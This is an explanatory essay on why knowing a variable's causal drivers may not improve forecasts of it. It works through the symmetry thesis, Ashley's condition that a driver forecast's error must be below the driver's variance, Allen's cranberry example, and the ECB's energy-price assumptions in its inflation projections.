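# Do causal drivers help forecasting? Why knowing what causes a variable may not help to predict it

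## Explaining, forecasting and intervening are three different tasks

A causal forecast predicts a quantity from its causes. For example, it might predict ice-cream sales from the weather, inflation from energy prices, or an election result from the state of the economy. In practice, forecasts that ignore causes often do as well or better, even though knowing why a quantity moves would seem to help predict where it will go next.

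Rain makes people buy umbrellas, but a shopkeeper who has to order November's stock in October does not know how wet November will be. Knowing that rain increases sales therefore does not change the order. The useful information is how many umbrellas the shop sold last month and how many it usually sells in November.

### Targets, drivers and benchmarks

The target is the quantity the forecaster wants to know in advance, here November's umbrella sales. A driver is a variable that causally affects the target, as rainfall affects umbrella sales. The benchmark is the simple forecast, made without the driver, that a driver-based forecast has to beat, such as the shop's average sales in past Novembers.

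Two benchmarks are common. The no-change forecast, also called the random-walk forecast, assumes the target will stay at its latest value. If the shop sold 260 umbrellas in October, the forecast for November is 260. For events that either happen or do not, forecasters use the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in the past. A shop that ran out of umbrellas in 6 of the last 60 months would put the chance of running out next month at 10%.

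Comparing forecasts takes a score. The usual one is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (actual value − forecast)²

If the shop's forecasts miss by 10, −20 and 30 umbrellas in three successive months, the squares are 100, 400 and 900, and their mean, the MSE, is about 467. Its square root, the RMSE, is about 21.6 umbrellas, in the same units as the target. Because of the squaring, one large miss raises the MSE more than several small ones with the same total.

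Whether a driver looks useful can depend on the benchmark. Ice-cream sales rise and fall with temperature, but both also follow the seasons, so adding temperature to a forecast that already accounts for the seasons may improve it little. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* therefore requires that adding a driver improve on a forecast from the target's own history, not just that the driver correlate with the target.

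### Forecasts made before and after the fact

An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew when making it, so any future values of the driver must also be forecast. An ex post forecast is made later with the same equation, using the driver's actual values for the forecast period.

Suppose the shop's records fit the rule "100 umbrellas a month, plus 20 for every rainy day". In October the shopkeeper expects ten rainy days in November, so the rule gives a forecast of 300 umbrellas. November has only four rainy days, and the shop sells 190. The ex ante forecast was therefore 110 too high. The ex post forecast, which uses the true four days, is 180, only 10 too low. The no-change forecast, which repeats the previous month's sales of 260, was 70 too high. The rule about rain is nearly right, but using it in October gave a worse forecast than assuming no change.

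An ex post comparison tests whether the equation captures how sales respond to rain, but only an ex ante comparison tests whether it would have helped anyone order stock. People easily confuse the two because historical data sets contain the actual weather but seldom the weather forecasts made at the time. *Causal models and predictors* warns against this confusion, since a forecast of next week's sales has to rely on next week's predicted weather. Some published forecasts also rest on a conditioning assumption, which is an assumed future path of the driver, so their accuracy depends on how accurate that path is.

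### Three questions about one quantity

A firm may want to know why its sales fell last month, what they will be next month, and how they would change if it spent more on advertising. All three questions are about sales, but a good answer to one can be useless for answering another.

Rain explains what happened last month but, as the shopkeeper found, doesn't help predict next month. A variable can also predict an outcome without explaining it. Across countries, the number of storks correlates with the birth rate (r = 0.62), and *Causal models and predictors* accepts that a forecaster who knows only how many storks a country has should use that number to predict births. The storks don't explain the births, and importing more storks would not increase them. The size of the country affects both numbers and would probably predict births better.

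The same chapter fits monthly sales of a product to advertising and finds about $48.77 of extra sales for each extra dollar of advertising. Since a firm usually knows next month's advertising budget, it can use this estimate to forecast sales. But it can't conclude that spending another dollar would bring in another $48.77, because good sales may enlarge the budget, or the firm may also stock its shelves better when it advertises. Forecasting the result of an action is a separate problem, and to solve it the firm would have to vary its advertising on purpose, ideally at random.

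### The view that an explanation is a late prediction

For a time, the leading philosophical account of science held that explaining an event and predicting it had the same logical structure. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deduction of the event's description from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. For example, when someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Someone who works through this argument after the dip has explained the drop, but they would have predicted it if they had used the same argument beforehand.

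Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction, had its premises been available in time. For example, people say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone, so by this standard it is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out the laws and most of the conditions.

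Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It claims that every explanation is a potential prediction and that every prediction is an explanation, as Salmon sets out in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. (Both claims concern deductions from strict laws; statistical cases need separate treatment.) The second claim has simple counterexamples. A sharp fall in the barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Mariners could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the causal connection. Machine learning has added similar cases. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, as primarily predictive, and finds that their accuracy does not guarantee a good explanation.

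The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim that every explanation could have been a prediction. In 1959 he argued that evolutionary biology explains but does not predict, as Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. His medical example is stronger. Only people who have had syphilis develop paresis, so an earlier infection seems to explain why a patient has it. Yet most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knows only that a patient was infected should forecast that the patient will not develop it.

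Defenders of symmetry answer that the infection alone explains too little. A full account would include whatever singles out the unlucky few, and a doctor who had that account in time could have made the prediction. This may well rescue the thesis as a point of logic, but it does not help the forecaster. In another of Scriven's examples, a bridge collapses from metal fatigue. Engineers can rule out overloading and outside damage and find signs of fatigue, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. The symmetry thesis tests an explanation ex post, using facts that may be learned only after the event, whereas a forecaster has to predict ex ante, from what is known beforehand.

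Most philosophers had given up the thesis by the late 1960s, according to Douglas. The way of thinking behind it lasted longer in applied statistics.

### Two ways to use the same regression

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Readers confuse the two because both may involve running a regression on the same data.

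An explanatory modeller wants the fitted equation to match the causal relation in a theory, while a predictive modeller uses the equation to get predicted values close to the actual ones. The theory links constructs, such as trust or poverty, that nobody measures directly, and the data contain only imperfect measurements of them. The explanatory modeller keeps a variable because the theory gives it a role, whereas the predictive modeller considers how strongly it is associated with the target, how good the data are, and whether its value will be available when the forecast is due. In Shmueli's example, the characteristics of the barrel help to explain a wine's quality but cannot be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine. The explanatory modeller tries above all to avoid a systematically wrong equation, but the predictive modeller accepts some systematic error to reduce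 estimation error. A model that omits a true cause can therefore sometimes predict better than the correct one.

Shmueli cites a search of the 1,072 papers that two leading information-systems journals published between 1990 and 2006. The search found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, of which only seven included proper predictive modelling or testing. Authors in these journals mostly took predictive power for granted, though the result may not hold for other fields.

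### Northcott's case for leaving the causes out

A purely predictive model does not try to represent the causes at work. In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, Northcott (2017) argues that only such models succeed in much of social science and in the study of natural systems outside the laboratory, even though the systems themselves are entirely causal.

A causal explanation has to identify real causes, and the evidence that it does must come from empirical success somewhere, whether in forecasts, experiments or detailed historical evidence. If a causal model predicts badly and nobody can test it in isolation, there is no such evidence for it. A researcher who keeps the model for insight therefore gives up accurate forecasts without gaining an explanation.

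Northcott's main example is the American presidential election. Political scientists have built "fundamentals" models from presumed drivers such as economic growth and incumbency. On one estimate, the best of them miss the incumbent party's vote share by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. This accuracy is modest, because it means an error of about 5 points in the gap between the candidates, and vote shares are rarely far from 50% anyway. The models have often picked the wrong winner. Fewer than 20 elections have good enough data, and rival models reach similar accuracy with different causes: one uses GDP growth and the president's approval rating, another real disposable income and military deaths abroad. Since models with different causes fit about equally well, their fit gives little reason to believe any one of them.

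Poll aggregators combine and adjust opinion polls without explaining why people vote as they do. In the 2012 US presidential election, several predicted the winner in every state and estimated Barack Obama's national share to within a few tenths of a percentage point of the result. On the morning of the election, bookmakers still gave Mitt Romney about an 18% chance of winning.

The aggregators had some advantage in this comparison because their winning forecasts came from immediately before the vote, when a poll comes close to measuring the target itself. Northcott notes that their accuracy falls at longer range, and that demographic variables can improve on the polls until election day is near. The example therefore shows that a late, direct measurement can predict better than causal drivers, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts made six months ahead. Polls also depend on background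 knowledge. Pollsters reweight their samples by age, income, likelihood of voting and many other factors, using assumptions about who will turn out, and Northcott traces the polling errors in the British elections of 2015 and 2017 to this reweighting.

A more serious problem is that a purely predictive model does not show when it will stop working. Douglas, writing before Northcott, values explanations as tools for generating new predictions. Someone who knows that air pressure moves the barometer can predict that it will be useless as a storm warning inside a pressurised cabin, whereas someone who knows only that its readings correlate with storms will learn this after a forecast fails. Northcott concedes much of this, acknowledging that an aggregator has to build a new model for each election and that one success does not guarantee the next.

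Northcott's other example, weather forecasting, can even be used to argue that causal knowledge helps forecasting. In 2017, the European forecasting centre's model was built on the equations of fluid motion, but forecasters had adjusted it by trial and error. They adopted a physically less realistic treatment of mountains because it gave better forecasts, and they left out a link between ocean and atmosphere because including it made the results slightly worse. Northcott concludes that theory is a source of ideas for the model, and that forecasters choose among them by how well they predict. That seems right, but theory was still plainly useful in building the model.

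How well causal knowledge applies in new conditions depends on how stable the causes are. Northcott, in *Prediction, history and political science*, calls causal knowledge the key to explanation, intervention and extrapolation, and accepts that accurate forecasts of outcomes do not supply it. But the chapter also describes causal relations outside the laboratory as usually fragile. The link between the economy and the vote, for example, shifts from election to election, so a cause established in one setting needs fresh evidence in the next. The objection to purely predictive models is therefore strongest when the mechanism is stable but the conditions are unfamiliar. Under familiar conditions, a driver belongs in a forecasting model only if it reduces the error.

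It can fail to do so, while being a perfectly genuine cause, in several ways:

- Nobody can forecast the driver well enough for it to help with the target.
- The forecaster takes a future path of the driver as given, and the driver follows a different one.
- The driver's effect is real but too small for the available data to pin down.
- The relation between driver and target changes after the forecaster has measured it.
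- The target is a market price, and traders have already acted on what they know about the driver.
- The outcome depends on the present state of something that nobody can observe.

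## When the driver must itself be forecast

The shopkeeper's rule about rain did worse than the no-change forecast only because the weather forecast was wrong. Whether a driver helps therefore depends on how accurately it can be forecast, and a short calculation gives the minimum accuracy needed.

### The break-even point

Suppose the target y depends on a single driver x:

y = a + bx + e

Here a is a constant, b is the effect of one extra unit of the driver, and e is everything else that moves the target. On average e is zero, and it is unrelated to x. Suppose the forecaster knows a and b exactly, so the only difficulty is forecasting the driver.

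A forecaster who leaves the driver out in effect assumes that it will be at its average. The error is then b times the driver's distance from its average, plus e. The average squared distance of the driver from its average is its variance, Var(x), so

MSE without the driver = b² × Var(x) + Var(e)

Now suppose the forecaster has a forecast of the driver, written x̂, and puts it into the equation in place of x. The error becomes b(x − x̂) + e. If the errors in x̂ are unrelated to e, then

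MSE with the driver = b² × MSE(x̂) + Var(e)

The two expressions differ in only one place, so including the driver improves the forecast only if MSE(x̂) is smaller than Var(x). The driver forecast must therefore be more accurate than assuming the driver will equal its mean.

For example, let b = 0.8, Var(x) = 25 and Var(e) = 9, so that b² is 0.64:

| Driver forecast | MSE(x̂) | MSE of the target forecast |
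|---|---|---|
| None: driver assumed average | 25 | 0.64 × 25 + 9 = 25.00 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.64 × 0 + 9 = 9.00 |
| Fairly good | 16 | 0.64 × 16 + 9 = 19.24 |
| Poor | 36 | 0.64 × 36 + 9 = 32.04 |

An ex post comparison, which uses the driver's actual values, would show that including the driver cuts the MSE from 25 to 9. With the poor driver forecast, the same correct equation has an MSE of 32.04.

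The size of the effect, b, does not appear in the condition. A stronger effect increases both the benefit of a good driver forecast and the harm from a bad one. If b were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the poor driver forecast would add about 28 to the MSE instead of about 7.

A forecast can be worse than always guessing the average. A forecaster who predicts booms and slumps at the wrong times will miss by more, because always guessing the average at least avoids predicting a boom that never arrives.

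### How far ahead forecasters can predict the drivers

Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, showed that including a driver makes the forecast worse whenever the mean squared error of the driver's own forecast, MSE(x̂), exceeds the driver's variance, Var(x). This holds for several types of model, not just a single equation. In Ashley's example, the driver forecasts that a firm could buy were so inaccurate that a univariate model, which uses only the target's own past, seemed preferable.

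Ashley then tested macroeconomic forecasts from a variety of sources. With a few exceptions, forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead commonly had an MSE larger than the variance of the variable being forecast. This was true of the growth rate of gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. A company that wanted to predict next year's sales from economic growth would often have done better to assume average growth than to use a forecast.

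The horizon matters because what is known about a driver today becomes less useful for predicting it further ahead. Suppose the driver in the example is persistent, so that on average 80% of its distance from its mean remains a month later. The best possible forecast from today's value then shrinks this distance by a fifth each month. A cruder method is the no-change forecast. The table shows both, and the MSE without the driver is 25 in every row.

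| Months ahead | MSE of best driver forecast | Resulting target MSE | MSE of no-change driver forecast | Resulting target MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 8 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 41.6 | 35.6 |

With the best driver forecast, the gain fades almost to nothing after eight months but never turns into a loss. The no-change driver forecast is nearly as good at one month, but by four months it makes the target forecast worse, because it assumes the driver will keep today's unusual value when the driver will have moved most of the way back to its average. If the driver had no persistence, the best forecast of it would be its average. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) gives an example with such a driver, in which the target responds one period late. Today's driver value helps to forecast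 the target one period ahead, but for any later period the best forecast is the target's average.

Some drivers, such as the price of oil, may have no fixed average to return to. Comparing the forecast errors for such a driver with its variance is misleading, because the variance grows as the sample gets longer and almost any forecast will look good beside it. The remedy in *How far can we forecast?* is to test forecasts of the change instead of the level, which means x̂ has to beat a forecast of no change.

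Sampling error also complicates the comparison. If the MSE of a driver's forecasts is 10% above the driver's variance over 30 quarters, the excess may be due to chance. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (Lin, Chou and Chou, 2011) therefore turns Ashley's criterion, which it calls Ashley's index, into formal tests. One test uses the ratio between the MSE and the variance, and another uses their difference. A third, Bayesian test lets the user combine the data with other information, such as a change in how national accountants define a variable. The paper applies the tests to forecasts of six variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of American forecasters.

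More recent data suggest that the limit Ashley found has changed little. In *The trouble with predictions* (2018), Breitung and Knüppel studied forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of many institutions. They covered the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly from 1996 to 2016, and looked for the longest horizon at which the forecasts were still informative. One of their tests compares the MSE with the variance, as Ashley did, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit was 1.5 quarters ahead on the variance test and 2 quarters on the correlation test. Consensus forecasts are often hard to improve on, so a company is unlikely to extend this limit much by finding a better forecaster.

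For consumer prices the median limit was three quarters on both tests, but this overstates how predictable inflation is. The forecasts were of the change in prices over a whole year, which is roughly the sum of four quarterly changes. When the forecast is for the current quarter, three of those changes have already happened, and when it is for two quarters ahead, one has. A forecaster with no insight into future inflation could therefore beat the average by adding up the known quarters and assuming average inflation for the rest. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that a limit of three quarters for the yearly rate suggests that forecasts of the quarterly rate are useful only for the current quarter.

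However, comparing a forecast with the variance is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because the variance measures distances from the average over the whole test period, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. In the 2021 version of *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel add tests against the average of the data up to each forecast date, which a forecaster could have used.

### Why extra information can make a forecast worse

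These findings seem to contradict a theorem. *Predictive Consequences of Using Conditioning or Causal Variables* (Granger and Thomson, 1987) compares forecasts based on two information sets, where an information set is everything the forecaster knows at the time. One set contains the other plus some causal variables. The paper shows that the larger set gives a smaller expected cost under a general cost function, meaning almost any way of scoring errors. Extra information should not hurt, because a forecaster who finds it useless can ignore it.

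The conflict is only apparent, because the theorem is about the best forecast that each information set allows. When making the forecast, the forecaster knows x̂ but not x, and treating x̂ as if it were x is usually not the best way to use it.

Suppose the poor driver forecast from the first table, x̂, is the true driver value plus random noise that has a variance of 36 and is unrelated to both the driver and e. If the driver averages 50 and x̂ is 60, most of the gap of 10 is probably noise, because the noise varies more than the driver does. The forecaster should therefore move the estimate of the driver only part of the way from 50 towards 60.

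Let w be the weight on x̂, with the remaining 1 − w on the driver's average. The weighted driver forecast has

MSE = (1 − w)² × 25 + w² × 36

The first term is the error from ignoring part of the driver's real movement, and the second is the error from letting in noise. Their sum is smallest when w = 25/(25 + 36) = 25/61, or about 0.41. The driver forecast is then 54.1 instead of 60, and its MSE falls from 36 to 14.75. The target's MSE is 0.64 × 14.75 + 9 = 18.44.

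The driver forecast raises the MSE from 25 to 32.04 at full weight but lowers it to 18.44 at the right weight. The forecaster could get the same result by averaging two forecasts of the target, with a 41% weight on the one that uses the driver and 59% on the one that doesn't.

Not every poor driver forecast can be rescued like this. Imagine a second forecaster whose predictions vary with a variance of 11 but have no connection with the driver. Their MSE is also 36, since 25 + 11 = 36, but the best weight on them is zero. The MSE of a driver forecast does not distinguish these cases. What matters as well is the covariance, Cov(x, x̂), which measures how far the forecast and the driver move together. If x̂ is right on average, its MSE splits into three parts, as in the decomposition that Breitung and Knüppel use:

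MSE(x̂) = Var(x) − 2 × Cov(x, x̂) + Var(x̂)

The best weight on x̂ is Cov(x, x̂)/Var(x̂). Substituting this into the decomposition shows that MSE(x̂) is below Var(x) exactly when the best weight is more than one half. Ashley's condition therefore tests whether full weight is better than no weight. If a driver forecast fails it, the best weight may still be above zero, for example 0.4.

This helps in judging Ashley's two interpretations of the macroeconomic results. One was that the available medium-range forecasts are no better than the average, so the variables are no use in forecasting models. The other was that forecasters should not plug x̂ directly into the equation. If the driver's forecasters had made the best use of their own information, the best weight on x̂ would be one and MSE(x̂) could not exceed Var(x), apart from chance variation in the sample. A persistent excess means that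 the forecasts vary too much, which supports the second interpretation, but it leaves open whether a smaller weight would make them useful.

The correlation test in *The trouble with predictions* bears on that question, because a positive correlation means that some positive weight would help. For Italian GDP growth, the forecasts were informative only one quarter ahead by the variance test, but five quarters ahead by the correlation test. For France, the limits were two and four quarters. Forecasts that contain some information but swing too widely would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the two tests also differ in how reliable they are in small samples, and they gave the same limit for GDP in most of the other countries.

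A forecaster can estimate the best weight by regressing the target on past *forecasts* of the driver instead of its actual values. The coefficient then includes the weight, so in the example it would be about 0.33 instead of 0.8. A reviewer proposed this method to Allen, whose *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* appeared in 1984. Allen preferred to screen out any driver whose forecasts have an MSE above the driver's variance, and thought the reviewer's method would give the same result if the driver forecasts were unbiased. The results would differ in the noisy example, where screening would discard the driver and leave the MSE at 25, whereas the regression would keep it and reach 18.44 with enough data. The regression needs a record of past driver forecasts, which many firms do not keep.

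The same idea applies to other sources of noise. Ashley's *Beyond Optimal Forecasting* (2006) considers forecasts that are noisy because the forecaster has estimated the model's coefficients from a small sample, and shows that pulling these forecasts towards zero by the right amount minimises their MSE. In simulations with many regression models, this usually improved the forecasts modestly when the noise was substantial. The improvement is smaller than an exact calculation would suggest because the forecaster has to estimate how far to pull.

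### When a driver forecast passes the test and still does harm

Allen points out that an MSE below the driver's variance does not guarantee an improvement. Ashley's own experiments suggested caution whenever MSE(x̂) is more than about 0.7 of Var(x). A driver can pass the variance test and still make the forecast worse for at least two reasons.

The target's own past may already contain much of the news about the driver. If umbrella sales have been high for two months, the weather has probably been wet, and if wet weather tends to persist, recent sales help to predict rain even for a shopkeeper who never looks outside. A benchmark that uses past sales will then beat the simple average. To improve on it, the driver forecast has to be more accurate than what one could infer about the driver from the target's history:

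MSE(x̂) < variance of x that remains once the target's past is known

In the running example, with a driver that keeps 80% of its distance from its average each month, a long record of the target leaves a variance of about 13.4 in next month's driver. The best forecast from the target's past alone therefore has an MSE of 0.64 × 13.4 + 9, or about 17.6. The "fairly good" driver forecast had an MSE of 16, which is well below 25, and gave a target MSE of 19.24. It beats the average but loses to the target's own history. (Combining the history with the driver forecast might do better than either.)

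A driver forecast can also be related to the other influences on the target, which the calculation so far has ruled out. If x̂ is correlated with e, then replacing x by x̂ changes the MSE by an extra amount, and the driver helps when

b² × MSE(x̂) < b² × Var(x) + 2b × Cov(x̂, e)

Suppose people who hear a forecast of a wet November buy their umbrellas in October. In years when forecasters predict a lot of rain, November sales will then be lower than the rule about rain implies, so Cov(x̂, e) is negative. A covariance of −4 is a correlation of only about −0.2 if x̂ is the driver plus noise, but with the fairly good driver forecast it raises the target MSE from 19.24 to 25.64, which is enough to make a useful driver harmful.

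The correlation can also make the sales forecast more accurate. People who forecast GDP look at consumer confidence, which may affect a shop's sales directly as well as through GDP. A GDP forecast would then contain information about e, so it would be useful partly for reasons other than GDP's own effect on sales. With a covariance of +4, the MSE falls to 12.84.

Allen found a case of harm in a forecast of the Massachusetts cranberry harvest. Ocean Spray, the growers' cooperative, wanted the forecast to decide how many storage bins to lease. The full model used data from 1932 to 1979 and explained 91% of the variation in yield per acre with a time trend, two changes in farming methods, and temperatures in December, February and July. The cooperative might need its first forecast in December, before anyone knows any of those temperatures.

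Allen forecast each temperature one month ahead from the past record. July failed the screen because its MSE of 3.20 exceeded the variance of 2.98. December and February passed narrowly. February had an MSE of 15.71 against a variance of 17.19, a ratio of 0.91.

| Model for cranberry yield | MSE |
|---|---|
| Yield's own past only | 97.08 |
| Trend and farming methods | 57.32 |
| The same, plus actual February temperature | 49.87 |
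| The same, plus forecast February temperature | 60.52 |
| Trend, methods, and actual December and February temperatures | 48.94 |
| Trend, methods, and forecast December and February temperatures | 62.07 |

Actual February temperatures improved the model, but forecast ones made it worse than leaving February out. The simple condition implies that they should have improved it slightly. One possible reason is that the trend and farming variables partly predict February temperature over this period, so the temperature forecast had a harder benchmark to beat. Another is that the temperature forecasts may have been correlated, by chance, with the other influences on yield. The December forecast did not noticeably worsen the model, mainly because its coefficient was so small.

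These errors come from the sample Allen used to fit the models, but forecasts for 1980 to 1983 confirmed the pattern. Allen advised forecasting in December from the trend and farming methods, and adding each temperature only after it had been measured. Long-range temperature forecasts are unusually poor, as Allen acknowledges, so other drivers may do better. The case is still a useful warning because the full model would have looked excellent in any test that used actual temperatures.

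### Why the reported margin of error is too small

A forecast often comes with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. For models with drivers, software usually calculates this range as if the future driver values were known. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that the intervals are too narrow unless the forecaster knows or can control those values. A firm that has fixed next month's advertising budget meets this condition, but a firm that relies on a forecast of GDP growth does not, nor does a central bank whose inflation forecast rests on an assumed energy price.

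The calculation goes wrong because it estimates the size of the errors from the fit to past data, where the model had the actual driver values. In the running example, those errors have a variance of 9. If they are normally distributed, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 × √9, or about 5.9. But with the fairly good driver forecast, the true MSE is 19.24, so the interval should be plus or minus 8.6. The reported interval contains the outcome only about 82% of the time.

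If the poor driver forecast is given full weight, the reported interval is still plus or minus 5.9 and contains the outcome about 70% of the time. It should be plus or minus 11.1. A forecaster who left the driver out would correctly report plus or minus 9.8. Someone who chose the forecast with the narrower interval would therefore pick the one with the driver, even though it is less accurate.

Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, showed how to correct this, giving formulas for the standard error of a forecast when the future drivers are uncertain, both for one equation and for a system of equations. In the simple case here, the correction adds b² × MSE(x̂) to the variance of the forecast error. MSE(x̂) should be the value for the horizon being forecast, so the interval should widen faster with the horizon than the standard calculation implies.

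The coefficients are uncertain too. Ericsson and Marquez (1989) report in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models* that practical calculations of forecast error usually allow for future random shocks but not for errors in the estimated coefficients. A forecast interval can therefore leave out both the error in forecasting the driver and the error in the coefficients.

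The agricultural economists Taylor and Tomek, quoted by Allen, objected to this correction, saying that an interval that allows for errors in the drivers is hard to compute and typically "so large that it is not useful for decision making". Allen replied that the MSE of forecasts made with forecast drivers is easy to calculate, and that a decision maker would rather have a wide interval than none. For Ocean Spray, a wide interval would at least have shown how many spare bins to lease, whereas an interval that assumed known temperatures could have left it with too few.

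## Inflation forecasts that rest on an assumed energy price

A central bank that forecasts inflation has much the same problem as Ocean Spray. Energy prices affect what consumers pay, but nobody knows what oil or gas will cost next year. Most central banks take a future path for energy prices from the financial markets, rather than forecasting it themselves, and treat it as given. This is called a conditioning assumption.

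The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, publishes inflation forecasts every March, June, September and December. *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) shows how its staff account for energy prices in these forecasts. At the time, a war in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes.

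### From the futures market to consumer prices

Staff first choose a cut-off date, after which they ignore new market prices. For the June 2026 forecast it was 21 May. They then average the futures prices from the ten working days up to that date. A futures contract fixes a price today for oil delivered in a later month, so contracts for successive months give a price path. The path in the June forecast started at $112 a barrel for the second quarter of 2026 and fell by 32% by the end of 2028.

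Models then convert the assumed price path into consumer energy prices, a step economists call pass-through. A rise in crude oil prices feeds into petrol prices quickly and in full. Wholesale gas and electricity prices take longer to affect household bills, and the delay differs between countries. The ECB expected consumer energy prices in the third quarter of 2026 to be 12.5% higher than a year earlier. Energy makes up a little under 10% of the price index basket. If its weight is 9%, this rise directly adds about 1.1 percentage points to inflation, which the ECB forecast at 3.4% for that quarter.

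Higher energy prices also affect inflation indirectly, by raising firms' costs. More expensive fuel raises air fares, and more expensive fertiliser raises food prices. These effects build up slowly, and the ECB expected them to peak only in the second half of 2027. Workers may then ask for higher wages to make up for lost purchasing power, which raises firms' costs again (a second-round effect). Finally, staff can adjust the forecast by judgement. In June 2026 they raised it slightly, because their standard models may understate the effects of a large energy shock.

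### Futures prices or constant prices

Forecasters choose the assumed energy price in different ways. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2022 the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and the US Federal Reserve used futures prices for the whole forecast period. The OECD and the Reserve Bank of Australia assumed that oil would stay at its current price, which is a no-change forecast of the driver. The Bank of England used futures prices for the first six months and held the price constant after that.

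The choice of assumed energy price matters most when futures prices are far from the current price, as they were in 2026. The ECB calculated what would happen if oil and gas stayed at their prices of 21 May. Oil would cost about $111 in 2028 instead of the $77 implied by futures prices. Inflation would be 3.3% instead of 2.3% in 2027, and 3.0% instead of 2.0% in 2028. The ECB aims for 2%, so its forecast that inflation would return to target in 2028 depended on using futures prices.

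The choice of convention mattered much less in 2021. Futures implied slightly falling oil prices, so assuming a constant price would have made the inflation forecasts slightly more accurate, but Chahad and colleagues call the improvement minimal compared with the size of the errors. Neither convention would have let forecasters anticipate the energy prices that followed.

### The ECB's accounts of its errors

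Inflation in the first quarter of 2022 was 2.0 percentage points higher than the staff had forecast in December 2021. This was their largest error one quarter ahead since the forecasts began in 1998. Chahad and colleagues calculate that assumptions and related errors in energy inflation contributed 1.6 of the 2.0 points, compared with about 0.2 points usually before the pandemic. Wrong conditioning assumptions, mostly about energy, explained on average about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022.

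Wholesale gas prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 540% higher than a year earlier, and electricity prices 390% higher. These growth rates were about four times the previous records, and futures markets had largely failed to anticipate them.

However, the three-quarters figure includes more than errors in futures prices. The calculation attributes to gas and electricity any error in energy inflation that oil and the exchange rate don't explain. That includes mistakes about pass-through to consumer prices, which was unusually fast. In some countries electricity suppliers raised consumer prices almost immediately, which had historically taken three to twelve months. Until shortly before then, the staff had also relied on an assumption for oil alone, because gas prices used to follow oil prices closely. Some of the error therefore came from a missing driver or a wrong coefficient, and more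 accurate futures prices would not have removed it.

The share of the error attributed to assumptions soon fell. In *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023) found that errors in food and other non-energy prices that the assumptions could not explain made up half of the total error in the third quarter of 2022. They made up nearly all of it in the fourth, when knowing the right energy price would hardly have improved the forecast.

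Energy has since become the main source of short-term errors again. According to the ECB, it explained about 60% of them in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Energy has this effect despite making up less than a tenth of the basket because its prices move far more than other prices. With a weight of 9%, a 3-point error in the energy inflation forecast shifts the total inflation forecast by 0.27 points. The forecast for the other 91% of the basket would have to be wrong by about 0.3 points to have the same effect, which is a large error for prices that change slowly.

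The 2025 errors were also small. One quarter ahead, they were in line with the pre-pandemic average of 0.3 points, and 60% of that is less than 0.2 points.

### An estimate from German growth forecasts

The ECB uses its own models' estimates of how energy affects prices to divide its forecast errors among their sources, and those estimates may be wrong. Another approach is to check whether past forecasts with less accurate assumptions were also less accurate. *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* (Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult, 2025), a study from the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), does this for forecasts of German GDP growth.

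The researchers collected 1,460 forecasts that 12 institutions had made for 1992 to 2019, along with the institutions' assumptions about the oil price, the dollar–euro exchange rate and the growth of world trade. Fewer than 700 observations had all three assumptions. They squared the difference between each assumed value and the actual value, and did the same for the forecasts of GDP growth. They then estimated how much a larger squared error in an assumption adds to the squared error in the growth forecast.

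An ordinary regression could mislead here because causation may run both ways. If Germany unexpectedly falls into recession, it buys less from abroad, so world trade also falls short of what forecasters assumed. The study therefore uses an instrument, a variable that predicts the assumption error but should affect the GDP error only through it. For each institution, the instrument is the average squared assumption error of all the other institutions for the same year and horizon. The study combines this with double machine learning, in which flexible algorithms first remove the variation that other variables can predict, and the final estimate uses only what is left.

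Heinisch and colleagues conclude that ordinary regression understates the effect of assumption errors, particularly for world trade. In the preliminary regressions they ran to choose their instruments, each extra unit of squared error in world trade growth added about 0.08 to the squared GDP error with ordinary regression, and a little over 0.10 with instruments for the trade error. At 0.105, misjudging trade growth by 3 points would add 9 × 0.105, or about 0.95, to the squared GDP error. A GDP forecast with no other source of error would then typically be wrong by almost one percentage point.

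For oil, the study calls the effect ambiguous. In the preliminary regressions it was statistically significant when the instruments were for the oil error, but not when they were for the trade error. That may be because the oil price can rise for different reasons. A supply disruption raises it and hurts German growth, but a world boom also raises it while German exporters do well.

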